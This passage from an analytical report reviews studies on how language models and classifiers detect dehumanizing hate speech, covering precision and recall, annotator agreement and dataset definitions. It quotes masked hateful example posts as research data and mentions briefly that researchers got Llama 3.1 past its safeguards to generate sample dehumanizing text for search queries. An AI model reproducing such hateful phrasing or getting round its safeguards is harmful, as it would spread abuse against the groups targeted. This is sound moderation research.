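- recall = 833 / 906 = 91.9%
- F1 = 2 × 0.724 × 0.919 / (0.724 + 0.919) = 81.0%

There were more than four false alarms for every miss. They were also unevenly spread across the kinds of hate, as the researchers' breakdown of each model's best configuration shows:

| Kind of hate | Claude's false alarms | Mistral's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 283 of 652 (43%) | 523 of 652 (80%) |
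| Animosity | 18 of 209 (9%) | 108 of 209 (52%) |
| Threats | 17 of 36 (47%) | 33 of 36 (92%) |
| Support for hateful people or causes | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The table unfairly makes Mistral look much worse than Claude. Mistral's 667 false alarms come from the zero-shot prompt, and Claude had 799 with that prompt. Most of Claude's advantage in the table comes from the "blatant" and "subtle" labels.

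Claude flagged 43% of the derogation but only 9% of the animosity, which covers implicit or subtle abuse, although both categories are hateful. Claude may therefore have applied the "blatant" label partly based on how openly hostile a text was, whether or not it denied anyone's humanity. A classifier that does this would also tend to miss subtle dehumanization.

Counting Claude's "subtle" answers as detections raised the number of dehumanizing texts it found from 833 to 890, adding 57 of the 73 it had missed. But false alarms rose from 318 to 820. Of the 559 texts for which "subtle" was Claude's strongest label, only 57, or about 10%, were dehumanizing by the dataset's labels. Claude usually flagged the weaker cases but couldn't distinguish them from ordinary hate, at least not the way the annotators did.

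Some of the disagreement may come from the annotators' labels. In one false alarm that Saffari and colleagues print, the writer tells a group to shut up and stay in the kitchen. The dataset labels this derogation, but Claude called it "blatant" dehumanization. Claude's answer is defensible, since the writer treats these people as having one use and no right to an opinion. It is harder to defend in a second example, where the writer threatens to beat up the next member of a group they see, which is violent but doesn't describe the victim as less than human. In a third, the writer complains that "illegals and refugees" get public money while struggling taxpayers get none. Claude called this "blatant" with the few-shot prompt and "subtle" with the explanation prompt, perhaps because of the word "illegals".

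Claude raised fewer false alarms when it had more precise labels to choose from. In the six-label experiment, where it could answer "derogation", its precision was 86% and its recall 71%. If these figures are for dehumanization, they mean about 105 false alarms and 263 misses. Claude most often mistook dehumanization for derogation, and GPT made the same mistake on about a third of the dehumanizing texts. The same model can therefore flag too much or too little depending on which answers the prompt allows.

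### The comparisons they missed

After reading some of the errors, Saffari and colleagues wrote that models frequently overlook dehumanization when an animal comparison or a denial of agency is implied. They print three examples that Claude or Mistral missed, without specifying which model missed which. Paraphrased, they are:

| Text | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights activists should back off, because a [TARGET] is the same thing anyway | found | missed | found |
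| Monkeys are frightening because they are so [TARGET] | found | found | missed |
| Which is smarter, a dog or a [TARGET]? Dogs, obviously | missed | missed | found |

The monkey text seems to be a complaint about monkeys, but it reverses the usual comparison, like the film narrator who described rats and then likened them to Jews. In the text about activists, saying that a [TARGET] is the same makes sense only if the reader remembers that these activists defend animals. The dog joke relies on ranking people above animals.

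A "found" in the zero-shot column is weak evidence that a model understood the text. With that prompt, Claude answered yes almost every time, and Mistral flagged 89% of the dehumanizing texts and 74% of the other hateful ones. Either model could have flagged the monkey text just because it names a group and sounds hostile. The missed dog joke is more informative, because the model flagged almost everything else.

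The model caught the joke only when it had to explain its answer. Writing out a reason might help because the model can then state the conclusion that the joke leaves unsaid. But the model missed the monkey text with the same prompt, and asking for explanations made little difference overall. Claude's F1 rose by about one point on the mixed set and fell by about one point against other hate.

The claim that models miss implied cases in particular is therefore based on reading examples, not on a count. The researchers didn't sort the 906 texts into stated and implied cases, so nobody can calculate recall for each kind. Sorting only the misses wouldn't be enough. For example, if 60 of Claude's 73 misses were implied, but so were 600 of the 833 texts it found, its recall would be only slightly lower for implied cases (91%) than for stated ones (95%).

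The evidence on denial of agency is even thinner. None of the three examples portrays people as passive or unable to decide, though the dog joke comes closest because it denies their intelligence. The finding is plausible, and the examples show that a model can miss an implied comparison with one prompt and find it with another, but not how often this happens.

### Differences between target groups

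Saffari and colleagues warn in their abstract that models over-predict dehumanization for some groups, such as gay men, and overlook it for others, such as refugees. The results for individual models are more varied. Mistral missed relatively many dehumanizing texts about refugees and South Asians, while Claude missed more about lesbians and immigrants. Mistral raised false alarms most often for gay men, Chinese people and trans people. Claude also raised more false alarms for some of these groups than for others, but fewer than Mistral did. Claude's F1 scores were fairly even across the ten most common target groups, though slightly lower for trans people and women.

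These comparisons are flawed because the researchers calculated each miss rate by dividing the misses by all the texts about a group, including those that aren't dehumanizing. This gives a higher miss rate to groups with a larger share of dehumanizing texts, even if the model detects dehumanization equally well for every group. Suppose a model misses one in ten dehumanizing texts about each of two groups. If 80 of 100 texts about the first group are dehumanizing, and 20 of 100 about the second, the miss rates will be 8% and 2%.

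The share of dehumanizing texts probably differs between groups. The mixed set has 99 texts about women and the other-hate set has 187. Since both sets contain all the dehumanizing texts, at most 99 of the 187 (53%) can be dehumanizing. For refugees the numbers are 57 and 68, so the share could be as high as 84%. Refugees may therefore have a high miss rate partly because a larger share of the texts about them were dehumanizing and could be missed.

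The researchers tested only whether each group's true error rate was zero, which a single error is enough to rule out. The errors they call statistically significant therefore can't show that the model treats one group worse than another. The samples are also small. If a model made 7 errors on the 68 texts about refugees, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 5% to 20%. The worry that models miss dehumanization of refugees is reasonable, and a larger test with separate rates for misses and false alarms could show whether it is justified.

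### Tests of newer models

Several studies from 2026 cover more recent models, although none repeats this experiment. The closest is *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six other models. It used an existing collection of social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated on ten questions. One question asks whether the comment dehumanizes the group, and others ask about things such as insults and violence. The models answered the same questions, worded the same way.

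To compare the raters, Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a statistical model that splits each answer into separate influences:

log-odds of the harsher of two neighbouring answers = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the rater − threshold between the two answers

A more reluctant rater needs a more hateful comment before giving a harsh answer. All nine models were less reluctant than the median human, so they generally flagged more. They were especially ready to call comments hate speech. But on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, they were generally more reluctant than expected from their other answers. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more reluctant (r = 0.52).

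One comment swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. Of the human raters, 65.2% thought it was dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models (22.2%). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally. The question's wording may encourage this, because its example of dehumanization is a comparison, and the comment apparently doesn't compare the immigrant to anything.

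The humans may have been wrong to call this comment dehumanizing. A rude demand that someone learn a language insults them without denying their humanity, so it would probably count as derogation under the definition used here. The researchers also picked this comment because disagreement about it was unusually large. Still, the result suggests a change from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet called nearly all hateful texts dehumanizing if it had no examples. These newer models use the word more sparingly than people do. If they reserve it for explicit comparisons, they may raise fewer false alarms but miss more implied cases. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't separate stated from implied wording.

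All nine newer models gave harsher answers than expected to comments about Muslims, and most gave milder ones to comments about gay people. Mistral erred in the opposite direction for gay men, raising false alarms, though the newer result covers all ten questions and not just dehumanization. Reversing the order of the questions also lowered GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving a harsher answer by a factor of 1.84. The effect of question order was significant only for the four least capable models.

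Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, tested smaller open models on six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including dehumanization. Their example of dehumanization is the claim that immigrants in Springfield were "eating the dogs", which never calls anyone an animal. Two trained annotators labelled posts from the 2024 US election, and the researchers selected 100 test items for each kind of rhetoric. Qwen3-14B did best, with an average F1 of 79.8%, a recall of 93.1% and a precision of 70.0%. Most of its errors were false positives, as in Claude's best result.

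The smaller models produced even more false positives. Gemma 3 1B had a recall of 97.6% but an accuracy of 44.3%. About 44% of the test items were positive, so labeling every item positive would give an F1 of roughly 61%, and Gemma's was 60.0%. All these scores are averages over the six kinds of rhetoric, so a model could score well and still be poor at recognizing dehumanization. Gerard and colleagues also used GPT-5 to find likely positive posts for the annotators, so posts whose hostility was too subtle for GPT-5 to detect were less likely to be among the positives.

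Other recent tests concern implicit hate, a broader category. For *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three annotators labelled 10,000 Persian tweets. They agreed less on whether hate was implicit (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether a tweet was hateful at all (0.69). They also used "explicit" and "implicit" differently from this report. They labelled a tweet that calls celebrities "little lapdogs" explicit, perhaps because it also contains an obscenity, and one about "beasts like Trump" implicit because it is figurative, though both openly call people animals. A model's score on implicit hate in this dataset would therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects comparisons that the reader has to infer.

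In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) measured what happens when hateful opinions are rewritten as reasonable-sounding arguments. They used a language model to rewrite each of 4,745 hateful posts as a general principle and a claim about the group. For example, a text might combine "Groups that increase crime harm the community" with the claim that [TARGETS] increase crime, and leave the reader to conclude that [TARGETS] should be expelled. Another version replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and a third hid the hostility behind disclaimers and hints.

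GPT-5 mini recognized 91.6% of the original posts as hateful, 70.4% of the arguments, and about half of the texts in each of the two vaguer versions, one with coded names and one with hidden hostility. The average for all 12 systems fell from 76.8% on the original posts to 43.5% on the arguments, 32.9% with coded names, and 21.2% with hidden hostility. The main test contained no harmless texts, so a program that labels every text hateful would score 100%. Part of the decline may be correct, because annotators who checked 500 texts of each kind could infer a hostile opinion from 85% of the arguments but only 64% of the texts with hidden hostility. A very good classifier might therefore flag only about two-thirds of the texts with hidden hostility, and GPT-5 mini's 49.8% is closer to that level than to 100%.

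Su and colleagues then gave three models the step that the texts left out, such as the statement that [TARGETS] harm the community. On the texts with hidden hostility, this raised the detection rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models can recognize hate but often fail to make the inference. This explanation is reasonable, but the added sentence is more openly hostile than the text it accompanies, and the model may simply have reacted to that sentence. The test had no harmless texts for comparison, so it doesn't show how often the model would have reacted the same way to those.

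## A dataset of nonhuman comparisons and denied human traits

In October 2025, Assenmacher and colleagues released a preprint about a dataset that labels animal comparisons and denials of human traits separately. It contains 16,000 posts from Twitter and Reddit, half in English and half in German. The dataset that Saffari and colleagues used has only one label for dehumanization, so it can't show whether a model that finds animal comparisons also finds denials of human traits.

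The researchers divided each of Haslam's two forms of dehumanization into nonhuman comparisons, which they call "explicit", and trait denials, which they call "implicit". This table gives the plainer names first:

| Category | Original name | What it covers | English posts | German posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalistic comparison | Explicit animalistic | Animals, diseases, "subhuman" creatures | 1,183 | 993 |
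| Mechanistic comparison | Explicit mechanistic | Machines, tools, other objects | 508 | 233 |
| Animalistic trait denial | Implicit animalistic | Uncivil, irrational, unintelligent, childlike, immoral | 1,371 | 1,179 |
| Mechanistic trait denial | Implicit mechanistic | Cold, passive, superficial, interchangeable, rigid | 991 | 684 |

The comparison counts don't quite add up. The two English categories total 1,691 posts, but the researchers count only 1,591 English posts with any comparison and say no post had both kinds. The trait-denial counts are consistent.

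About 44% of all the posts are dehumanizing by these labels. This percentage doesn't show how common dehumanization is online, because the researchers searched specifically for dehumanizing posts.

### Three ways to find candidates

Assenmacher and colleagues began with a 1% sample of tweets from 2013 to 2023, a 10% sample from 2019 to 2022, and Reddit comments from 2013 to 2023. They kept posts that named a possible target group or used a word such as "they", "those" or "these". Searching for these words also found posts that never name the group, such as "they're swarming in again".

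The list of groups has some odd gaps. Under religion, the English list has only words for Jews, so a post about Muslims could enter the dataset only through a pronoun or another listed word, such as "Arabs". Several entries are slurs that contain the name of an animal, so a post that uses one already compares its target to an animal.

The researchers then searched these posts in three ways:

1. **Templates.** They took statements from psychology questionnaires and substituted different groups and traits. "[TARGETS] are childish in their decision making" thus becomes one template about women, another about immigrants, and so on. Three versions of SBERT, a program that turns a sentence into one embedding, compared every post with every template. The researchers kept the 0.5% of posts that each version ranked as most similar to a template, about 380,000 in all.
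2. **Neighbours of known examples.** They collected the dehumanizing posts from existing English datasets and found the three most similar posts to each in their own data, leaving out exact copies. The existing datasets mostly contain animal comparisons, so the researchers didn't use this method for trait denials.
3. **Model-written queries.** They had Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, write realistic examples of each category, trying various ways around the safeguards that stop it from producing such text. They then searched for real posts that resembled these examples.

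The invented posts served only as search queries and aren't in the dataset. If they were, a classifier trained on the data might learn to recognize Llama's style instead of dehumanization.

The three searches produced nearly 500,000 candidates. For each language, the researchers drew 4,000 likely comparisons and 4,000 likely trait denials for annotation, favouring the posts most similar to a query. This is the share of each kind of candidate that most annotators then judged to be dehumanizing:

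| Category | Templates | Model-written queries | Neighbours of known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalistic comparison | 54% | 21% | 16% |
| Mechanistic comparison | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Animalistic trait denial | 75% | 54% | not used |
| Mechanistic trait denial | 40% | 65% | not used |

Templates did best in every category except mechanistic trait denial, where Llama's examples found more. Surprisingly, the neighbours of real dehumanizing posts had the lowest yields, possibly because similar posts often share a topic but not a comparison. For example, the nearest neighbour of a post that calls people rats could be a complaint about actual rats.

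A search can have a high yield and still cover a category poorly. The template about childish decisions is openly worded, so the posts closest to it probably are too. "Somebody had better decide this for the [TARGETS]" shares almost no words with the template, and an embedding may not capture what they have in common. Templates may therefore have reached a 75% yield partly by finding the easiest cases.

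To check that the searches hadn't just returned the same post over and over, the researchers measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between dehumanizing posts that the same method had found. It averaged 0.79 for comparisons and 0.80 for trait denials, so the posts were quite varied. But posts can differ in topic, style and target group and still all be blunt, so we can learn little from these averages about how many implied cases the dataset contains.

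### What the annotators highlighted

Three workers from Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, read each post. They first said whether it was offensive to a person or group, then highlighted any dehumanizing words and the words that referred to the target, including pronouns. In one example from the instructions, "Some women these days have no morals whatsoever", a worker would highlight the claim about morals and the word "women".

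The instructions told workers to highlight a comparison or trait denial only if the author endorsed it. This rule excluded a migrant's angry reply to someone who had called migrants cockroaches, as well as the post "Women. Aren't. Animals." The instructions also excluded compliments such as "strong like a lion". Unlike Mendelsohn and Budak's metaphor scores, these labels are therefore meant to separate a slur from an objection to it.

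The researchers turned the highlights into one final label per post by majority vote. They settled the rare ties by hand. A tie occurred when, for example, one worker saw an animal, another an object and the third nothing.

Workers labeled comparisons, animalistic traits and mechanistic traits in separate tasks with separate instructions. A label of "not dehumanizing" therefore means only that a post lacks the kind of dehumanization that task covered. For example, a post that calls a group childish should get this label in the comparison task, but it would count as dehumanizing in the animalistic trait task. The trait instructions include the reverse case, a hateful post about women that uses a slur literally meaning female dogs. Workers were supposed to mark it as offensive but highlight nothing. Anyone who merges the tasks into one dataset would have to recheck the negative examples.

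The trait tasks also use a broad definition of dehumanization, which includes claims that a group has "no manners" or that people are dishonest or stupid. Haslam's model supports this, since civility, morality and reason are among his uniquely human traits. But people routinely call politicians liars and idiots, and the target list includes both main US parties. Under a narrower definition, much of what the workers highlighted might count only as derogation, which could be another reason the yield for animalistic trait denial was so high.

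Workers' answers to the question about offensiveness are some of the best evidence that dehumanization can be polite. Of the 4,000 English posts in the trait tasks, most workers found a trait denial in 2,362 but considered only 2,009 offensive. So at least 353 posts deny people a human trait without being offensive, and the true number is probably higher, because some of the offensive posts contained no trait denial. In the English comparison task, by contrast, workers considered 2,202 posts offensive but found a comparison in only 1,591.

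### Why the scores don't isolate implied comparisons

The names "explicit" and "implicit" suggest that the dataset can show how well models detect implied dehumanization. It can't, because the instructions put stated and implied wording together in both kinds of task, as these examples from them show:

| | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nonhuman comparison ("explicit") | People who are "filthy little pigs" | "A wild flock of [TARGETS] quickly flies away" |
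| Trait denial ("implicit") | "Some women these days have no morals whatsoever" | Watching Republicans "feels like babysitting a room full of toddlers" |

The instructions describe the flock sentence as an indirect comparison because it never calls anyone a bird. Workers had to highlight both direct comparisons, such as the one to pigs, and indirect ones, but nobody recorded which were indirect. A model could find every direct comparison, miss every indirect one, and still get a high score if most of the posts use direct comparisons.

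The highlights already show which words the workers had in mind, so someone could sort the existing posts by deciding whether those words state the comparison or imply it. In English, about 1,200 posts would need sorting for animalistic comparisons.

The two categories also overlap in content. One example of mechanistic trait denial is a joke that seeking compassion from Republicans is "like asking a thermostat for a hug", which denies them warmth by comparing them to a device. Another example likens talking to old people to reprogramming an old computer.

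The dataset also has no separate score for denial of agency. "Passive" is one of five mechanistic traits, alongside coldness and superficiality, while "irrational", "unintelligent" and "childlike" are grouped with rudeness and dishonesty as animalistic traits. Someone described as cold or dishonest can still be seen as able to plan and make decisions. A model that does well on either category may therefore be detecting traits like coldness and rudeness while missing descriptions of people as helpless.

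### How far annotators agreed

Assenmacher and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 0.577 therefore means that annotators disagreed about 42% as often as they would have if someone had shuffled their labels. These are some of the results:

| What workers highlighted | English | German |
|---|---|---|
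| Animal comparison | 0.577 | 0.702 |
| Disease comparison | 0.459 | 0.468 |
| "Subhuman" comparison | 0.275 | 0.358 |
| Unintelligent | 0.392 | 0.693 |
| Childlike | 0.267 | 0.284 |
| Passive | 0.151 | 0.269 |
| Irrational | 0.124 | 0.165 |
| Interchangeable | 0.102 | 0.142 |

Workers agreed most on animal comparisons and much less on "subhuman" comparisons, a vague category that includes monsters, savages and "creatures". Someone who calls a rival party "hateful ugly creatures" might mean that its members aren't quite human, or might just be insulting them.

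Agreement on passivity, the trait closest to denied agency, was very poor. The English workers disagreed about 85% as often as chance would predict. This may be partly because the label is rare. Shuffled labels seldom conflict when a label is rare, so a few real conflicts are enough to lower alpha. The task is also hard, because a post that says people "just nod along" could be calling them passive, shallow or cowardly.

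Both English trait-denial categories had an alpha of about 0.29. For the mechanistic category, this is higher than the alpha for any of its five traits, so the broad label is more reliable than the narrower ones. Workers seem to have agreed more often that a post denied some mechanistic trait than on which one. A researcher who used only the posts marked "passive" would be relying on some of the weakest labels in the dataset. For animalistic traits, however, workers agreed more on "unintelligent" than on the category as a whole.

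Three of the researchers labelled a test sample themselves, following the same instructions, and at first agreed about as well as the crowdworkers had, so carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the disagreement. The researchers then discussed the disputed posts over several rounds until they settled on an answer. The models were trained on the crowd's labels but scored against these agreed ones, which are probably better.

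Agreement was higher on the six kinds of hostile rhetoric that Gerard and colleagues studied. Their two trained annotators reached a mean Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, of 0.643 before discussing their answers. However, GPT-5 had picked out likely positives and likely negatives for them, and many of the negatives were presumably easy. In the dataset by Assenmacher and colleagues, even the negative posts resemble dehumanization, because the searches selected posts that did. Gerard and colleagues also dropped the cases their annotators couldn't resolve, which makes a test easier for both models and people.

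### Models before and after training

Assenmacher and colleagues compared 14 methods on each category. The methods included older hate-speech classifiers, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The researchers gave the Llama models the annotators' instructions, both without examples and with 20, and also fine-tuned the models on the new data. They tested GPT-4.1 with and without examples but didn't fine-tune it.

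Without examples, GPT-4.1 did better than Llama but was still weak overall. Its one good result was an F1 of 0.72 on mechanistic trait denial. Giving models a few examples improved their scores by 12% on average, and fine-tuning helped more. These are the best average scores over the four categories:

| Model | Setting | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Fine-tuned | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 0.76 |
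| HateBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | Few-shot | 0.73 |

After fine-tuning, the larger Llama model was barely better than the smaller one, and it did worse on animalistic comparisons. HateBERT, a much smaller model adapted to abusive language, came close to both. For someone with labelled data and a limited budget, the small models look like good value.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they appear. The preprint reports F1 without precision, recall or the share of dehumanizing posts in each test set. That share determines what a program would score by flagging every post. Suppose the 4,000 English trait-denial posts were split evenly between the two trait tasks, which had equal numbers of workers, and the test sets have the same mix as the full data. About half of the posts in the mechanistic task would then be dehumanizing, and flagging every post would give an F1 of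 0.66. Under these assumptions, GPT-4.1's 0.72 is only a little better.

For animalistic trait denial, 69% of the posts would be positive, and the always-yes score would be 0.81, higher than any average in the table. But the score would be 0.23 for mechanistic comparisons and would average about 0.54 over all four categories, so the fine-tuned models clearly learned something. If the researchers used balanced test sets, the always-yes score would be 0.67 in every category. Either way, an average over the four categories can't show whether a model is good at detecting trait denial.

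Fine-tuning helped most with the two animalistic categories. The researchers attribute the gain on trait denials to learning about indirect animal comparisons, and the gain on comparisons to seeing more varied denials of human traits. By their own definitions, these two explanations seem to be swapped, which is an easy mistake to make because "implicit" has two meanings.

The published version of *Beyond the Explicit* (2026) compares 15 methods and reports much larger improvements over zero-shot prompting, 39% on average with a few examples and 65% with fine-tuning. The gap between 12% and 39% may be this large because the two versions included different models or calculated the average differently. Training data helped in both versions. In the published version, language models that were given examples or fine-tuned did about as well on trait denials as on comparisons, and slightly worse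 on mechanistic than on animalistic dehumanization.

### The dogs that toxicity classifiers missed

Three of the methods were existing classifiers that had not been trained on the new data: HateBERT, MetaHateBERT and Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. Assenmacher and colleagues found that these classifiers did reasonably well on openly hostile animalistic posts, such as one that likened an ethnic group to a virus that is "most unwanted everywhere". They failed to flag the joke that some dogs are Republicans, which the fine-tuned language models could detect.

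This is the study's clearest evidence about implied animal comparisons, but it is only one post. The researchers present it as typical of the indirect language these classifiers miss, but they don't count such posts.

Perspective also may not have made a mistake by its own standard. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that people would probably leave the conversation. A mild joke about dogs might not drive anyone away. So Perspective is the wrong tool for finding dehumanization, even if it measures toxicity well. Their review of 241 papers gives reasons to doubt that it does, as earlier studies found that Perspective missed implicit hate and labelled counter-speech hateful.

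Nobody will be able to repeat this part of the test once Perspective shuts down, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. Its scores also weren't stable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which a later version reclassified about 10,000 texts in a well-known collection from toxic to non-toxic. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which record how it behaved but can't show how it would score a new post.

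### Counter-speech and ambiguous posts

Assenmacher and colleagues read posts from the test data, which had 800 for each category, to find errors that most of the fine-tuned models still made. They sorted these errors into types but didn't count them.

The researchers also looked at correct answers. The models rightly accepted a post that says there are no male or female earthworms, just earthworms. The researchers take this as a sign that the models don't simply react to animal names. This is encouraging, but the post doesn't mention people. "Women love cats", which the annotators' instructions give as a harmless example, would be a better test because it mentions both a group of people and an animal.

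For comparisons, most false alarms came from ambiguous posts. One post included the phrase "calling it the Chinese Virus again", which could liken Chinese people to a virus or could be a political jab about where the virus came from. Another described [TARGETS] as "a filthy people/culture". The annotators considered this prejudice without a comparison, but models tended to label it dehumanizing. The case is borderline because vermin metaphors rely heavily on the idea of filth.

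For mechanistic comparisons, the models more often missed cases, especially posts that treated women as sexual objects. They also missed posts that called people "scum" or "filth", words that refer to things but that the crowdworkers had usually marked as "subhuman", an animalistic label. The models were trained on the crowdworkers' labels but scored against the researchers' labels, so some of these errors may only reflect a disagreement between the two groups about the category.

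Counter-speech caused trouble mainly in the trait-denial categories. One post claims that all poor people live on welfare and "leech off" hard-working Americans, then ends with "Yeah, right….". Another says that something would make a group "brainless sheep, and I don't think they're that way at all". Most of each post is the insult, and only a few words reject it. To classify the first post correctly, a model has to recognize that "Yeah, right" is sarcastic and reverses everything before it.

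Both posts come from the trait-denial tests but mention animals, another sign of how much the categories overlap. They also show why the instruction to highlight only endorsed claims didn't solve the problem. The instruction kept counter-speech out of the positive examples, but the models still had to learn the difference from whatever counter-speech the training data happened to contain.

Other errors came from posts that are ambiguous even to a careful reader. "They look the same as Turks and blend in really well among Turks" might treat people as interchangeable, or might describe how easily someone goes unnoticed. Another post, "they're actually maggots over there", is an insult if "they" are people and a literal description if they are larvae. The preceding message would probably resolve the ambiguity in both cases, but annotators and models saw each post alone. A test that requires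 a yes or no answer to such posts partly measures whether a model guesses the same way as the annotators.

### Between English and German

Assenmacher and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on English or German data and tested it on the other language. These models did about as well as models trained on the test language, and better than models given only a few examples. On German mechanistic comparisons, the model trained on English beat the one trained on German. The researchers attributed this to the amount of training data, since the German data has 233 positive examples and the English data has 508.

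This is useful for moderating posts in languages with little labelled data, but the experiment covered only the two comparison categories. It doesn't show whether a model that learns to recognize passivity or childishness in English posts can also do so in German. Trait denials might transfer less well, because they often depend on tone and phrasing rather than on a noun with a direct translation.

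English and German are also an easy pair because they are closely related and many animal insults, such as calling someone a pig or a rat, work in both. The meaning of an animal can change between cultures, as Waśniewska's example of dogs shows, so a model trained on English might misjudge a comparison whose force depends on beliefs English speakers don't share.

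## Why classifiers miss implied dehumanization

A model that misses the joke about the dog and the [TARGET] may have failed to infer what the joke implies, or it may have inferred this but still treated "dehumanization" as too strong a label. Training on more indirect comparisons might fix the first problem, and a clearer definition in the prompt might fix the second. Other possible causes include the labels in the training data and missing context. Researchers have tested few of these explanations experimentally, and mostly on hate speech in general.

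### Definitions that list animals

Classifiers may miss implied dehumanization because the people who label their training data miss it. If the labeling instructions explain dehumanization with examples that compare people to vermin, labelers may pass over a post that treats people as helpless, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which describes the dataset that contains the dog joke, defines dehumanization as perceiving or treating people as less than human. It says this often means describing groups as "leeches, cockroaches, insects, germs or rats", and cites Mendelsohn and colleagues for the list. It leaves out denial of agency, which Mendelsohn and colleagues also count as a component of dehumanization.

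Other datasets have similar definitions. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020) labelled tweets from the start of the pandemic and included dehumanization as a secondary flag, which annotators rarely used. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes how the comments that Sachdeva and Boudol later gave to newer models were labelled. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built a dataset about sexism in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, and *Attention at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) lists the dataset's eleven detailed classes, one of which covers dehumanization. In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) collected texts specifically for detecting dehumanization.

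| Dataset | Size | Where the texts came from | What counts as dehumanization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic tweets | 20,000 | Tweets with hashtags about the virus and East Asia, half of them chosen for a hostile hashtag | Comparing people to insects, weeds or viruses |
| Entries written to fool a classifier | 41,255 (906 dehumanizing) | Trained annotators wrote them | Treating people as less than human, often by calling them leeches, rats and so on |
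| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 | Social media comments | Denying a group human-like qualities, for example by comparing it to an animal, insect or disease |
| Online sexism | 20,000 | Reddit and Gab comments | "Dehumanising attacks & overt sexual objectification" |
| Subtitles and political forums | 918 | Passages with a keyword for a group, an animal or moral disgust | Negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust, animal metaphors or objectification |

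Only the last definition mentions agency, and the dataset contains few examples of denied agency. The two annotators agreed that 55 texts were dehumanizing. By the published percentages, 23 of these contained animal metaphors, 6 denied someone's agency, and 16 were negative evaluations. Some of the negative evaluations might count only as derogation under a narrower definition.

Joshi (2025) went further and searched for terms on a fixed list. Saffari and colleagues point out that such a search will often miss metaphors and denials of people's mental states. Platform policies could cause the same problem. If a policy works by listing forbidden comparisons, moderators may leave up a post like "Somebody had better decide this for the [TARGETS]", and their decisions will then make poor training labels.

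Another weakness of the dataset with the dog joke is that each hateful entry has at most one type. An implied comparison could be labelled as dehumanization or as animosity, which covers implicit and subtle abuse, but not both. Vidgen and colleagues describe dehumanization as one of the more overt kinds of hate. Their classifiers misclassified 24.8% of the dehumanizing entries, compared with 46.4% of those labelled animosity. The gap could be because annotators put many of the implied comparisons under animosity, or because dehumanization is easier to detect. Nobody has relabelled the 3,439 animosity entries to find out. The annotators can't have relied entirely on the list of vermin, though, since they labelled the dog joke as dehumanization.

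Classifiers also follow their datasets' definitions less closely than this explanation assumes. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) fine-tuned two small language models on each of six hate-speech datasets. They then used HateCheck, a set of short, obvious test sentences, to check whether the models followed the definitions that came with the data. Most didn't. Models trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed much of the hate against groups that its definition covers. Models trained on the dataset with the dog joke did better, but they flagged attacks on white people, which that dataset's definition excludes. In the training data, 746 entries containing "white" were labelled hateful and 394 were not, and many of them expressed white supremacy.

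The examples therefore seem to matter more than the wording of the definition. Khurana and colleagues didn't test dehumanization separately, and they used simple sentences on purpose, so nobody has yet tested whether animal-based definitions cause classifiers to miss implied cases.

### Hostile words

A classifier that learns to react to the word "white" could also learn to react to swearing and insults. It would then do well on openly hostile posts but miss dehumanizing posts that are politely worded.

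Engelmann and colleagues compared a simple program that relies on such words with a trained classifier. The simple program uses the average positive or negative tone of the words in a text, together with the list of keywords. The classifier is HateBERT, fine-tuned on 90% of the labelled texts:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and tone | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned HateBERT | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

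For every 100 dehumanizing texts, the simple program finds 75 and wrongly flags about 240 texts that aren't dehumanizing. HateBERT finds 55 and wrongly flags about 30. Hostile words are therefore common in dehumanizing texts but are weak evidence of dehumanization on their own.

The simple program's recall is inflated because the researchers had used the same keywords to collect the texts. The dataset therefore excluded implied comparisons that contain none of these words, and neither program was tested on them. HateBERT's scores may also be inflated. Its unrounded recall is 54.62%, and a single test would need at least 119 dehumanizing texts to produce that figure, but only 92 texts of any kind were left after training. Either the researchers averaged several tests, or HateBERT had been trained on some of the test texts and their labels.

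HateBERT found some less obvious cases in the unlabelled data, such as "Ending a relationship is kind of like pulling off a bloodsucking leech". The sentence compares two actions, and the reader has to infer that the former partner is the leech. But "bloodsucking leech" is conspicuous, so HateBERT may have flagged the sentence without making that inference.

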